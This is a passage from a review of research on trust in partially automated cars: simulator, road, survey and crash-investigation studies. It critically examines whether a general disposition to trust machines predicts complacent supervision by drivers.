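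During partial automation, the students kept their hands on the wheel, monitored the system on a tablet beside the instruments, and braked if they thought it had failed. Five of the 20 trials in each automated condition contained a real hazard that the automation missed. In the other 15, the system worked normally or its sensors raised a false alarm. The scoring penalised unnecessary braking, so the students had to distinguish real failures from false ones.

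Before the students drove, Tang's team measured their initial trust with a 12-item questionnaire about trust in automation. The students also completed a Chinese version of Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale and the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire.

The students were better at telling real hazards from other trials under partial automation (d′ = 0.81) than under full automation (d′ = 0.28), where a d′ of 0 means guessing. They took an average of 3.45 seconds to brake under partial automation and 2.60 seconds when driving by hand. They spent 32% of their fixation time on the instrument area under partial automation and 7% under full automation. This difference partly reflects where the information was, because the tablet was next to the instruments and the display for full automation was on the windscreen.

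Students' initial trust in automation was not reliably correlated with changes in their gaze (−0.03), sensitivity (−0.10) or braking time (0.01) between full and partial automation. Tang and colleagues mention earlier research that also found no significant link between general propensity to trust and response times in handovers.

These null results are weak evidence. With 30 people, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.35 in either direction. Five hazards also give only a rough measure of detection. If a student had a 63% chance of detecting each one, their detection rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The analysis also used changes between two automated conditions, so a student who was equally complacent in both would have shown no change.

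#### The case for "social complacency"

Braking time increased more from manual driving to partial automation among students who had more trust in people. The increase was 0.60 seconds larger for each additional standard deviation of interpersonal trust (B = 0.60, p = 0.035, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.15). Yet students with more trust in people had reported less trust in automation before driving (correlation −0.42).

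Tang's team call this "social complacency". They propose that people who are used to relying on others treat the automation as a teammate and leave more of the work to it, even if they say they don't trust it. If so, researchers who only ask drivers about machines would miss a risk that they could detect by also asking about other people.

The comparison with manual driving makes this hard to establish. The students braked on all 20 manual trials, so they had little to decide. Under partial automation they had to work out whether the system had failed, and they lost points for braking unnecessarily. A student who took longer may have been checking more carefully. Students also braked on an average of 7.93 trials under partial automation, although only five had hazards. With a d′ of 0.81, this suggests that they braked for about 63% of the hazards and on about 32% of the other trials, so roughly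 60% of the braking times came from false alarms.

Interpersonal trust was almost unrelated to changes in gaze (−0.10), sensitivity (0.05) and braking time (0.07) between full and partial automation. If trusting students had left the work to the automation, they would be expected to watch it less or miss more failures, and the gaze and sensitivity results show little sign of either. Nothing in these results ties the slowing to partial automation in particular.

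Chance is another possible explanation. The paper's introduction predicts slower reactions among people with high interpersonal trust, but the results section presents this analysis as exploratory. The correlation table compares six questionnaire scores with six measures of change, for a total of 36 pairs. About two would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and four were. None would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The link between interpersonal trust and slowing also falls short of significance (0.34) when calculated from ranks, a method that gives less weight to extreme scores.

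Psychoticism, which in Eysenck's questionnaire covers hostility and a lack of concern for others, predicted the same slowing slightly better than interpersonal trust did, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.39. Trust in the car as a teammate does not easily explain this result, because there is no clear reason hostile people would feel such trust.

The size of the effect is doubtful too. A slope of 0.60 seconds and a correlation of 0.39 imply that the gap between the two braking times had a standard deviation of about 1.55 seconds. But the braking times had standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.26 seconds, so the standard deviation of the gap cannot exceed their sum, 0.94 seconds. That would make the slope at most about 0.36 seconds. The correlation may still be right, but the 0.60 is not a reliable estimate of the delay in seconds.

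Two other correlations have unexpected signs. More neurotic students scored higher on interpersonal trust (0.39), although anxious people might be expected to trust others less. Interpersonal trust was also negatively correlated with trust in automation, whereas Scholz and colleagues found a positive correlation in a much larger sample. A reversed score for interpersonal trust would explain both results. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but if it happened, the slower students were the ones who distrusted people.

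Every student also drove with partial automation last. Tang's team adjusted for trial order when they compared conditions, but the result for interpersonal trust uses one difference per student. Students who tired more quickly would have slowed down more at the end. A replication would need to vary the order, include women and older drivers, and measure both trust in people and propensity to trust automation.

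### Learning from a system's limits

Most of these experiments had people use an unfamiliar system for less than an hour. In two simulator studies at the Technical University of Munich, published in 2026, 45 people made five 25-minute drives through city traffic over about ten days, imagining each time that they were going home from work. The Level 2 car let them take their hands off the wheel but warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute.

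For the 22 people in the first study, the car handled everything until the fifth drive. In the second study, every drive included five situations the car could not handle, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, and the car alerted the 23 participants four seconds before they had to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive in both studies, the car failed without warning. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and continued towards a construction barrier, with nearly six seconds left before a collision.

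Drivers who had encountered the system's limits responded sooner. In a random pair with one driver from each group, the driver who had encountered limits would respond faster about two times in three. Two drivers in the group without limits hit the barrier and six more came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it, compared with one and three in the group with limits.

Drivers who had experienced the system's limits trusted it less and looked at the instruments more. Both groups had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, probably because the warnings limited how long they looked away. Measuring only that share would not have revealed any difference between the groups, even though they responded differently to the failure.

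The researchers conclude that drivers adapt mainly to what happens during their drives, and less to how long they spend in the car. This is plausible, but they did not assign people to the groups at random. They ran the studies several months apart, and other differences between the samples could have contributed to the result. Most participants were young men. The announced limits may also have kept people in practice at taking over, regardless of their effect on trust.

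The researchers measured dispositional trust with Körber's propensity items, which all participants answered before the first drive, but the published analysis uses the scores only to describe the samples. The researchers name individual differences as a topic for later work. The three crashes in total were too few to show much about who crashes, though response times and gaze recordings from five drives might reveal more.

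### What one surprise failure can measure

In most of these experiments, each driver meets a single unexpected failure. One failure per driver is enough to compare two designs or two sets of instructions, because chance variation averages out over a group, but it is a poor measure of any individual driver.

How a driver responds to a failure depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose one driver looks away 20% of the time and another 40%, and that a driver is caught out if looking away when the failure starts. The probability that only the less attentive driver is caught out is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and the probability that only the more attentive one is caught out is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. In the remaining 56%, both drivers get the same result. A single failure therefore ranks them correctly less than a third of the time, although one looks away twice as much as the other.

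The same problem can be expressed as a reliability. If each driver has a personal probability of crashing in a given event, the reliability of one crash-or-no-crash result is:

reliability = variance of drivers' probabilities ÷ (average × (1 − average))

On the Volvo track, 28% of drivers crashed. Nobody knows how much their individual probabilities of crashing varied, but a standard deviation of 15 percentage points would put many drivers below 15% and many above 40%. The reliability of a single outcome would then be 0.15² ÷ (0.28 × 0.72), or about 0.11. If the same drivers faced an equally surprising event again, 36% of those who crashed the first time would crash, compared with 25% of those who did not.

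At that reliability, a questionnaire that correlated at 0.30 with drivers' true probabilities should correlate at only about 0.10 with one observed result. A study would need around 780 drivers to reliably detect a correlation that small, about ten times as many as encountered the obstacles that the car did not brake for on the Volvo track.

With these numbers, eight failures per driver would raise the reliability to 0.5 if each failure tested the same thing. But drivers learn quickly. In Leeds, 19 of the 75 drivers crashed in the first critical event and only four in the second, 10 to 15 minutes later. The second event measured how drivers respond once they know that the car ahead may brake. Even if all four had also crashed the first time, the correlation between the two results would be only 0.41, because 15 drivers would have crashed only in the first event.

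Failures that differ from one another may keep surprising drivers for longer. In the Volvo experiment, the car also drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. If drivers' responses to the two events were unrelated, about two drivers would be expected to be in both groups. The researchers did not report how many were, which would be a small but direct test of whether some people consistently fail to intervene.

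A graded outcome, such as the shortest time to collision, would also preserve more information than a count of crashes, but it would still depend partly on where the driver happened to be looking when the failure began. Researchers could reduce this element of chance by triggering the failure only when the driver's eyes are on the road, although they would then be testing whether drivers act on what they see rather than whether they were watching.

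## Field studies, owner surveys and crash investigations on public roads

Researchers cannot safely surprise drivers with a hidden obstacle on a public road, so field studies mostly show how people supervise partial automation while it is working, though in real traffic and with real danger. To test dispositional trust, a field study must measure both drivers' general tendency to trust automation and their behaviour at the wheel. Most measure trust in the car being driven, or behaviour alone. None of the results below comes from a scale of complacency or of general propensity to trust machines.

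### Accompanied drives

A short drive can change which situations people trust a car to handle but barely change their overall trust. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, studied 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, a rural road and an urban road, and tried two cars from Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo. An expert in the front passenger seat explained the systems and prompted people to use them. Participants rated how much they trusted the car to handle each of 12 situations without their taking over, on a scale from 1 to 5, before the drive, straight afterwards and two weeks later.

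Trust rose significantly in two situations and fell in five. For keeping lane and distance in average motorway traffic, the mean rating rose from 4.21 to 4.62. For a motorway curve, where most drivers had seen the car's limits, it fell from 3.63 to 2.81. It also fell for situations that no driver had met on the drive, such as a deer crossing the road. A single overall score would have hidden most of this change, because average trust across all 12 situations fell only from 3.29 to 3.10, while the gap between the most and least trusted situations grew from 2.20 to 2.77 points.

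Drivers also disagreed more about curves after the drive (the standard deviation rose from 1.10 to 1.37). A general disposition might explain who lost trust and who kept it, but the study provides little evidence on this because its closest equivalent to a trait measure was one question about attitudes to new technology. Answers to that question had no significant effect on the ratings. Walker and colleagues reported no driving behaviour, so their results concern only trust. All the drivers had also heard a presentation and an expert's explanations, which may have changed their ratings as much as the driving did.

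Trust in the technology rose in another study, in which researchers observed 21 drivers using a partially automated car in ordinary traffic on a public highway. The drivers rated themselves less engaged when the car was automated than when they drove by hand. The researchers reported complacent attitudes and behaviour, but they also saw drivers switch the automation off by accident and carry on as though it were still driving. An observer could mistake this confusion for complacency. The researchers traced the confusion to awkward controls and unclear signals, so a questionnaire about how closely automation needs to be watched would probably not predict it.

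Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, inferred complacency and overtrust from video of people driving with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on the road. They argue that drivers lack proper support in their new monitoring role. The videos are useful evidence of how people behave, but they can't be used to test whether trust predicted that behaviour, because the behaviour is the only evidence of trust.

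### Trust ratings and conflicts with the car

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, measured trust and behaviour separately. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla for about an hour near Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with adaptive cruise control and steering support. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked how much they trusted the situation and, when the automation was on, how much they trusted the automation.

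With the automation on, drivers trusted the situation (84%) more than they trusted the automation (75%). Stapel and colleagues attribute the gap to drivers' confidence in themselves. If they are right, drivers who expect to be able to correct the car may relax without fully trusting it, and a questionnaire about machines would not measure that self-confidence.

The researchers also counted conflicts, such as steering against the lane centring or braking to switch off the cruise control. Conflicts between drivers and the lane centring occurred about three times a minute. Trust after the trip was not significantly correlated with any kind of conflict, with correlations ranging from −0.27 for braking to 0.22 for steering. These analyses included only about 23 drivers, so a correlation would have to be about 0.56 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. As on the Volvo track, drivers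 rated their trust after driving, so the conflicts could have changed it.

Another test measured where drivers kept their feet while using cruise control. They had a foot on or above a pedal for about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that they were ready to step in. Drivers did not keep their feet further from the pedals when their trust was higher (correlation of −0.02). But this analysis compared each driver with themselves over the trip, whereas dispositional trust concerns differences between people. Trusting drivers may still rest their feet on the floor more than distrustful ones do.

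The car also limited how much drivers could rely on it, because its steering support could not hold the lane without their help. If the car detected no steering from the driver, it began to swerve and eventually switched the support off. The researchers had planned to ask people to go along with the car's steering as much as they safely could, but had to leave that condition out of the analysis for this reason. Trusting and wary drivers may behave much alike in such a car, but could differ more in one that steers well for minutes without help.

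Among the 12 people with no experience of adaptive cruise control, the standard deviation of trust scores rose from 7 percentage points before the drive to 17 afterwards. The group is small, but one would expect this increase if newcomers start with similar vague impressions and then draw different conclusions from the same hour on the road. Their answers to a questionnaire before the drive would have varied too little to predict much.

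Stapel's team used their eye tracker to measure pupil size rather than gaze direction, so the study did not measure monitoring directly. They hoped to use pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance to detect when a driver felt at risk. Skin conductance responded most clearly on average, but a neural network trained on all three signals could not reliably tell single moments of risk from uneventful driving. For now, researchers still have to ask drivers how much they trust a car on the road.

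### A week of commuting

An experimenter in the back seat probably makes people drive more carefully. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) avoided this by lending ten people a Tesla Model S for a week and filming them on their daily commute along a busy interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable doing.

Drivers spent 74% of their glance time looking at the road ahead and 13% looking at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away during a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that partial automation may make drivers more willing to take an occasional very long look away, which is easy to miss in averages.

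The published results cover how Autopilot affects gaze, but not how the driver's trust does. Ten people would be too few to study trust anyway, since a correlation would have to reach 0.63 to be significant. If a week of video raised the reliability of the gaze measure from 0.5 to 0.9, the earlier example of trust and gaze would need about 120 drivers instead of about 215, which is still 12 times as many as took part.

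Comparisons between drivers can also mislead when people choose when to use the automation. Suppose a wary driver uses it only in light traffic and looks away 20% of the time. A trusting driver uses it for equal amounts of time in light and heavy traffic, looking away 25% of the time in light traffic and 10% in heavy traffic. The trusting driver looks away 17.5% of the time overall and so appears more attentive, despite looking away more than the wary driver in light traffic. A study of trust on public roads therefore has to compare drivers in similar traffic.

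### What owners report

Surveys can reach hundreds of weekly users of partial automation. The largest relevant survey took place between November 2020 and January 2021. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Toyota recruited drivers at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, in owners' clubs and online forums, and among Toyota employees.

*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 89% of respondents trusted their car to keep its speed and distance, and 88% agreed that they monitored its performance most of the time. Only 22% agreed that they engaged in other activities while using the automation. But 79% said they always monitored the road when driving manually, compared with 62% when using partial automation. Seven people said they slept at least occasionally with the system on.

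The researchers had expected the statement about monitoring the car to help measure trust, but they left it out because it did not fit well with the other trust items. Merritt's team similarly found a weak relationship between trust and attitudes to monitoring. However, nearly everyone claimed to monitor, so the answers varied too little to correlate strongly with anything, and the result is not strong evidence that trust and monitoring are separate.

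Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) used data from the same survey in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* They analysed responses from 628 people who had both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in a car no more than four years old, and who used them together at least monthly. The paper therefore examines much the same people more closely and does not add a second sample.

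The researchers built a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together, in which most of the variables are tendencies inferred from several survey items. They measured trust with three statements about the respondent's own car, so the measure largely reflects learned trust. They measured side activities with two statements, one that the respondent engaged in other activities while using the automation and one that they used it because it freed time for such activities. "Other activities" could mean texting or just talking to a passenger.

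People with more trust reported more side activity. In the structural equation model, a difference of one standard deviation in trust went with an average difference of 0.31 standard deviations in side activity among people who felt equally safe. The model explained 9% of the variance in side activity. The simple correlation between the two scores was lower, at 0.18, partly because the model corrects for measurement error. At that correlation, about 56% of people with above-average trust would also be above average in side activity. The researchers also asked about monitoring but did not estimate a path to it from trust.

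#### A coefficient printed twice

The researchers then added age, gender, education, driving history, personality and the car's performance as possible causes of trust and perceived safety. The table for this larger model lists the path from trust to side activity twice, as 0.31 and as −0.04.

| | First model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust → frequency of use | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Trust → perceived benefits | 0.73 | 0.56 |
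| Trust → side activity | 0.31 | 0.31 or −0.04 |
| Perceived safety → side activity | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Variance in side activity explained | 9.0% | 1.3% |

The coefficient of −0.04 is probably the correct one, because the table's last row gives the explained variance as only 1.3%. Trust and perceived safety were positively correlated, so coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12 would together explain at least 0.31² + 0.12², or about 11%. With −0.04 in place of 0.31, and the correlation of 0.48 between trust and perceived safety reported earlier in the paper, the model would explain about 1.1%, which is close to the printed value. The 0.31 was probably carried over by mistake from the first model.

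If so, the link between trust and side activity disappeared in the larger model. The larger model fitted the data worse, with a CFI of 0.83 compared with 0.94, so the first result could still be right. But a link that depends this much on which other variables are in the model is weak evidence that trust leads owners to do other things at the wheel.

#### Personality and trust in one's own car

The larger model also estimates how disposition relates to trust in a particular car. People who described themselves as more nervous and less relaxed trusted their car less (−0.18) and felt much less safe in it (−0.41). Extraversion made no significant difference. Ratings of the car mattered more, especially ratings of how well it detected lane markings (0.38) and how smoothly it changed speed (0.33).

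The indirect effect of nervousness through trust would be −0.18 × 0.31, or about −0.06, with the more favourable coefficient for side activity, and less than 0.01 with the other. Both effects are far too small to identify individual drivers.

The survey also asked respondents whether they were "generally trusting", which is about the closest it came to measuring dispositional trust. That item and another about finding fault with people were meant to measure agreeableness, but the researchers dropped both because they did not form a reliable scale. The correlation of the "generally trusting" item with trust in the car and with side activity would still be easy to calculate.

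### When both scores come from one questionnaire

When people rate both their trust and their behaviour in one questionnaire, the two scores can correlate for reasons unrelated to driving. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and someone who loves their car may rate everything about it highly. As with the Monitoring scale, people may also match their answers to sound consistent.

In this survey, the items the researchers kept for trust and side activity were all worded so that agreement gave a higher score. If a general tendency to agree accounted for 15% of the variance in each score and the scores were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be √0.15 × √0.15 = 0.15, close to the 0.18 in the survey. The same problem applies to the strong relationship between trust and ratings of the car's performance, because an enthusiastic owner may overstate both their trust and how well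 the car performs.

Bias can also weaken a correlation. Nordhoff and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave overly positive answers because of the controversy about Autopilot. An owner who wanted to defend the car might claim to trust it completely and never to look away, which would make higher trust appear to go with *less* side activity. If this tendency also accounted for 15% of the variance in each score, it would cancel out the tendency to agree. We cannot tell from the survey alone which tendency was stronger.

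Drivers may also be unaware of some of their own behaviour. They can remember whether they sent a message, but few could say how long their longest glance at the screen lasted. Interviews can reveal behaviour that ratings miss. In separate interviews that Nordhoff's team conducted with 103 Tesla users, drivers described falling asleep with Autopilot on and manipulating the steering wheel. The researchers associated such behaviour with overtrust, but their interpretation again relies on drivers' own accounts.

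Asking about trust weeks before asking about behaviour would reduce the problem, and filming the behaviour would largely remove it. A correlation of 0.18 between questionnaire scores and filmed behaviour would be more convincing than the same correlation between two parts of one survey.

### Who becomes an owner

People who deeply distrust partial automation are less likely to buy it, and those who get it anyway with a new car may never switch it on. Owners who use it regularly are therefore a selected group whose trust is high and varies little. The survey shows a mild version of this. On a five-point scale, trust in the car to keep its speed and distance averaged 4.41 (SD 0.85) in the 2021 analysis and 4.49 (SD 0.77) in the 2023 analysis, which excluded the least frequent users and some other respondents.

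Less variation in trust means a smaller correlation with behaviour, even if trust has exactly the same effect on each person. If people select themselves on trust alone, the correlation among owners is:

correlation among owners = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among all drivers, and u is the standard deviation of trust among owners divided by its standard deviation among all drivers. Suppose that r is 0.30 and only the more trusting half of drivers buy and use the system. If trust follows a normal distribution, u is about 0.60, and the correlation among owners falls to 0.19. A study would then need about 225 people instead of 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

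A psychologist who wants to know whether a disposition affects supervision should use the correlation of 0.30. For a manufacturer that wants to find the owners most in need of training, 0.19 is the right figure, because the manufacturer can work only with people who own the car.

People's other reasons for buying the system can distort the results further. A distrustful person may buy it because of a long, tedious commute, which could also make them more likely to use a phone while driving. Among owners, low trust could then be associated with more side activity without causing it. Researchers can partly adjust for this by recording how far people drive and on what roads.

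Lending cars to people who have never used the system, as in the study of Dutch ministry employees, avoids sampling only people who chose to buy it. But beginners with an expert beside them do not behave like owners driving alone on a familiar road. It would be better to measure drivers' general trust and attitudes to monitoring first, then lend cars for months to drivers with a wide range of scores.

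### What crash investigations can establish

*Trust in automated vehicles* notes that NHTSA and the Dutch Safety Board have analysed crashes related to overtrust in driving automation. The best-known findings of this kind come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents and determines their probable cause.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. In its 2017 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also cited Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods.

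The investigators based their finding of overreliance on more than the missed truck. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The investigators also found that both drivers had enough time and a clear enough view to prevent the crash, yet the car's driver did not respond. The record of the whole trip partly addresses Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from a single miss. It is still indirect evidence, because a steering wheel sensor cannot show where a driver is looking.

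In March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. In 2020, the NTSB attributed the crash to the system's limitations and the driver's failure to respond. It concluded that he had relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed to his complacency. Phone records showed that the game was active during the trip, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash.

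This driver had also told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, so he knew about the failure that killed him but still relied on the car there. The records are consistent with three explanations. He may have had a high general level of trust, lost track of where he was while looking at the phone, or expected to have time to correct the car as he had before.

In these reports, "overreliance" describes what a driver did on one trip in one car. To attribute a crash to a trait, investigators would need a measure of that trait taken before the crash, and even a high score would not show that the trait caused it. If, for example, a quarter of owners scored high on complacency potential and were twice as likely as the others to have a crash of this kind, high scorers would account for only 40% of such crashes. Half of the high scorers' crashes would still have happened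 if their risk had been the same as everyone else's.

Relatives' descriptions of the driver can't replace a score taken before the crash, because people who know about the crash tend to remember details that fit it. Investigators also see only the crashes. Many other owners may take their hands off the wheel for just as long without crashing, and unless researchers know how common such long hands-off periods are, they can't calculate how much these add to the risk.

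Researchers could test the link directly by giving a questionnaire to many new owners and recording their later crashes. Suppose one owner in 1,000 has a crash each year in which the automation is on and the driver fails to respond, and owners in the upper half of the scores have twice the risk of those in the lower half. Researchers would then need about 70 crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which means following about 70,000 owners for a year. Near misses and ignored attention warnings are much more common, and many cars could record them automatically, so a study that used them could be far smaller.

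## Separating the trait from trust learned from one system

An owner who trusts a partially automated car may trust most machines, or may just have had a car that worked well for two years. Both kinds of owner would give the same answers in a survey about the car. But a general disposition to trust machines should show up before the owner drives the car and again with the next car they buy, while trust learned from one system need not show up at either point.

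### What would count as a separation

Hoff and Bashir arrived at their three layers by organising published findings. Showing that dispositional and learned trust come apart in the same people takes four kinds of evidence:

- Different scores: people with the same general propensity should often differ in how much they trust a particular car, by more than measurement error can explain.
- Different causes: a malfunction or a good manual should change trust in the car and leave general propensity roughly where it was.
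- Different change over time: learned trust should move during the first few drives, while people's rank order on propensity should hold for months or years.
- Different predictions: propensity should predict trust in a system the person has never used. Learned trust should be the better predictor of how they supervise the system they learned it from.

The year-long retest of the PTT-A scale supports the view that propensity to trust is stable. But no one in that study was getting to know a particular car during that year, so it can't show that propensity stays stable while trust in a specific system changes.

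### Two trust scales that barely agree

A weak correlation between a propensity scale and a scale of trust in one system is not necessarily good evidence that the two measure different things. A 2024 analysis from Old Dominion University gives a reason to be careful. The researchers pooled four of their experiments, in which 129 students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated alarm and repeatedly rated their trust in it on two questionnaires. One, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 items about trust and distrust. The other, which Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017, covers three grounds for trust that Lee and See had proposed: what the automation does, how it works, and why its designers built it.

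The researchers used a multilevel factor analysis to examine variation within and between people separately. They tested whether a person's answers to different items rose and fell together from one trial to the next, and whether people who gave higher answers on some items also gave higher answers on others.

The two questionnaires were only weakly related, although both are supposed to measure trust in the same alarm. Jian's trust items predicted all three parts of the other questionnaire, with small to medium effects, but the distrust items predicted none of them. The researchers therefore doubt that studies should reverse-score the distrust items and add them to the trust items, as many do. A driver can be both confident in a machine and wary of it, and would then get the same middling total on Jian's scale as a driver with no strong opinion.

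If two scales of trust in the same alarm agree this poorly, a low correlation between propensity to trust and trust in a car may come from differently worded items rather than from two kinds of trust. A fairer comparison would keep the wording the same and change only the object, for instance from "machines" to "this car".

The between-person results don't isolate a trait either. All the students used the same kind of alarm, so a student who rated it highly throughout may trust machines in general or may have come to trust this alarm in particular.

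### Trust during a first drive

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019, show how quickly trust in one car can change. The simulated car had Level 3 automation and could overtake by itself on a motorway. Participants played a tablet game while it drove, though the researchers told them they were responsible for supervising it. Participants rated their trust on a scale of 1 to 7, up to 12 times in one session.

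In the first experiment, 31 people rated their trust in the car at an average of 4.59 before using it and 4.96 after a practice drive. For 15 of them, the car then worked without a fault, and their trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over seven overtaking manoeuvres. For the other 16, the car malfunctioned halfway through, when it gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre.

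The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation would prevent the drop. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors. They also experienced a malfunction during practice.

| Participants | Before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
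| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second experiment, malfunction without explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction with explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

For people without a malfunction, the columns show ratings at the same points in the drive. This comparison matters because the researchers used seven items just after the malfunction but only five at the earlier and later points, so some of the dip could come from the change of questionnaire. Compared with people who had the same preparation but no malfunction, the unexplained malfunction still lowered ratings by about half a point in both experiments. The explanation seems to have prevented most of the drop. However, each of these malfunction groups had only 11 or 12 people, and the researchers did not directly test whether the two drops differed.

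Takeover requests had a similar effect. The first request lowered average trust from 5.52 to 5.28, but trust recovered by the next rating. Trust fell again after another request near the end and had not recovered by the last rating, which came after only one more stretch of automated driving.

Trust in a car responds within minutes to what the car does and to what people hear about it. The researchers did not repeat a propensity scale alongside the trust ratings, so we don't know whether these drivers' general view of machines also changed during the session.

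In all six groups across the two experiments, the standard deviation of the ratings was smaller at the end of the main drive than at the start. Shared experience may have overridden the differences people arrived with. But by then the averages were around 6 out of 7, and ratings can't differ much when most of them are near the top of the scale.

### Whether the trait's influence fades

Many researchers expect disposition to matter most when people first encounter a system. *Trusting Robocop*, a paper on trust in an autonomous robot, also reports this pattern from earlier research. The classic source for automation is Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen's *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), which contrasts dispositional trust with "history-based" trust, which comes from using a system. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020), in *Do you still trust me?*, summarise its finding that dispositional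 trust influenced how trustworthy people considered the automation before they used it, but not after extended use.

This pattern would separate the two kinds of trust by what predicts them. But finding a significant effect at one point and not at another doesn't by itself show that the effect differs between them, because the difference between the two effects may not be significant.

The correlation between propensity to trust and trust in a system can also shrink while the trait's effect stays the same. Among the newcomers to adaptive cruise control in Stapel's road study, the standard deviation of trust rose from 7 percentage points before the drive to 17 afterwards. Suppose that people one standard deviation higher in propensity rate their trust 3.5 points higher, both before and after. The correlation would then fall from 3.5 ÷ 7 = 0.50 to 3.5 ÷ 17 = 0.21, because experience added variation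 in trust that the trait doesn't explain. Researchers who want to show that the trait's influence fades should therefore report the difference in rating points as well as the correlation.

Disposition could also have a lasting indirect effect. *More Than a Feeling*, a paper on trust in a service robot, hypothesises that propensity to trust shapes initial trust, which in turn shapes what people learn. A driver who starts out trusting a car's automation would use it more, and so collect more evidence in its favour.

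#### Personality and trust after driving

A 2021 paper from the Ulm group tested whether personality predicts trust in automated driving after people have some experience of it. The researchers arranged traits in three levels. Extraversion, neuroticism and self-esteem formed the broadest level, and affinity for technology and trust in other people formed the middle one. The level closest to the outcome consisted of propensity to trust automation and how acceptable people found automated driving beforehand. The researchers refined this model in one study, and it fit well in an independent sample. It explained much of the variance in trust in both.

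That counts against the idea that disposition stops mattering once people have used the system, and the replication makes the evidence more convincing than a single exploratory analysis would. But the acceptability of automated driving is an attitude to one kind of machine and is closely related to initial trust. A person who already likes the idea of a self-driving car will probably trust the one in the simulator, regardless of their attitude to other automation, such as cash machines. The variance explained by the whole model therefore can't all be attributed to a general trait.

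Another Ulm simulator study suggests how disposition might affect learned trust. Participants reported how anxious they felt before their first drive with a highly automated car and rated their trust after driving for a while. More anxious people trusted the car less. People with higher self-esteem and more confidence in their own abilities were less anxious, and their lower anxiety accounted for at least part of their greater trust. Depressive symptoms were linked to trust only through anxiety, and believing that one can control events was not linked to trust.

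The researchers did not manipulate anxiety, so something else could cause both the anxiety and the distrust. But if personality affects trust through anxiety, a calm introduction might weaken personality's influence. That would be hard to explain if personality affected trust directly.

#### What people make of a failure

Gibson's team studied what happens when a partner breaks a promise. In a game with real money, 49 students made loans to a partner who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes. The partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, promised to repay the loan plus half of the earnings. The partner kept this promise for three rounds, paid less than promised in the next two, and paid in full in the last.

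Average trust initially rose by 0.27 points a round, then fell by 1.06 points when the partner first broke the promise. The drop was smaller among students with a higher propensity to trust other people. Each additional point on the propensity scale reduced it by 0.54, about half the average drop. Propensity did not significantly predict trust at the start. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in Merritt and Ilgen's study.

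The result is fragile, because the 0.54 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 1.05. Gibson and colleagues tested four dispositional scales against several features of trust and suspicion. That made 24 combinations, so about one would be significant by chance even if there were no real effects. An alternative scale of trust in people showed no effect on the drop (−0.01). The students also answered questions about trust in people rather than machines, and the partner had broken a promise, which a lane-centring system can't do.

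Unlike Gibson, Dzindolet and Pop both found in earlier work that people with high expectations reacted more strongly when automation failed. These findings are compatible with Gibson's if a generous attitude differs from an expectation of perfection. People with either would tend to score high on a propensity scale.

### Three patterns of trust, and a formula

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, examined in more detail how each person's trust changed after automation succeeded or failed. They had 130 people look for threats in drone photographs while doing a tracking task with a joystick. An automated detector gave advice that was right between 62% and 70% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, once they had seen whether the detector was right.

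Chung and Yang modelled each person's trust, from 0 to 1, with a formula that keeps a running balance of good and bad experience:

expected trust = (a + s × successes) ÷ (a + s × successes + b + f × failures)

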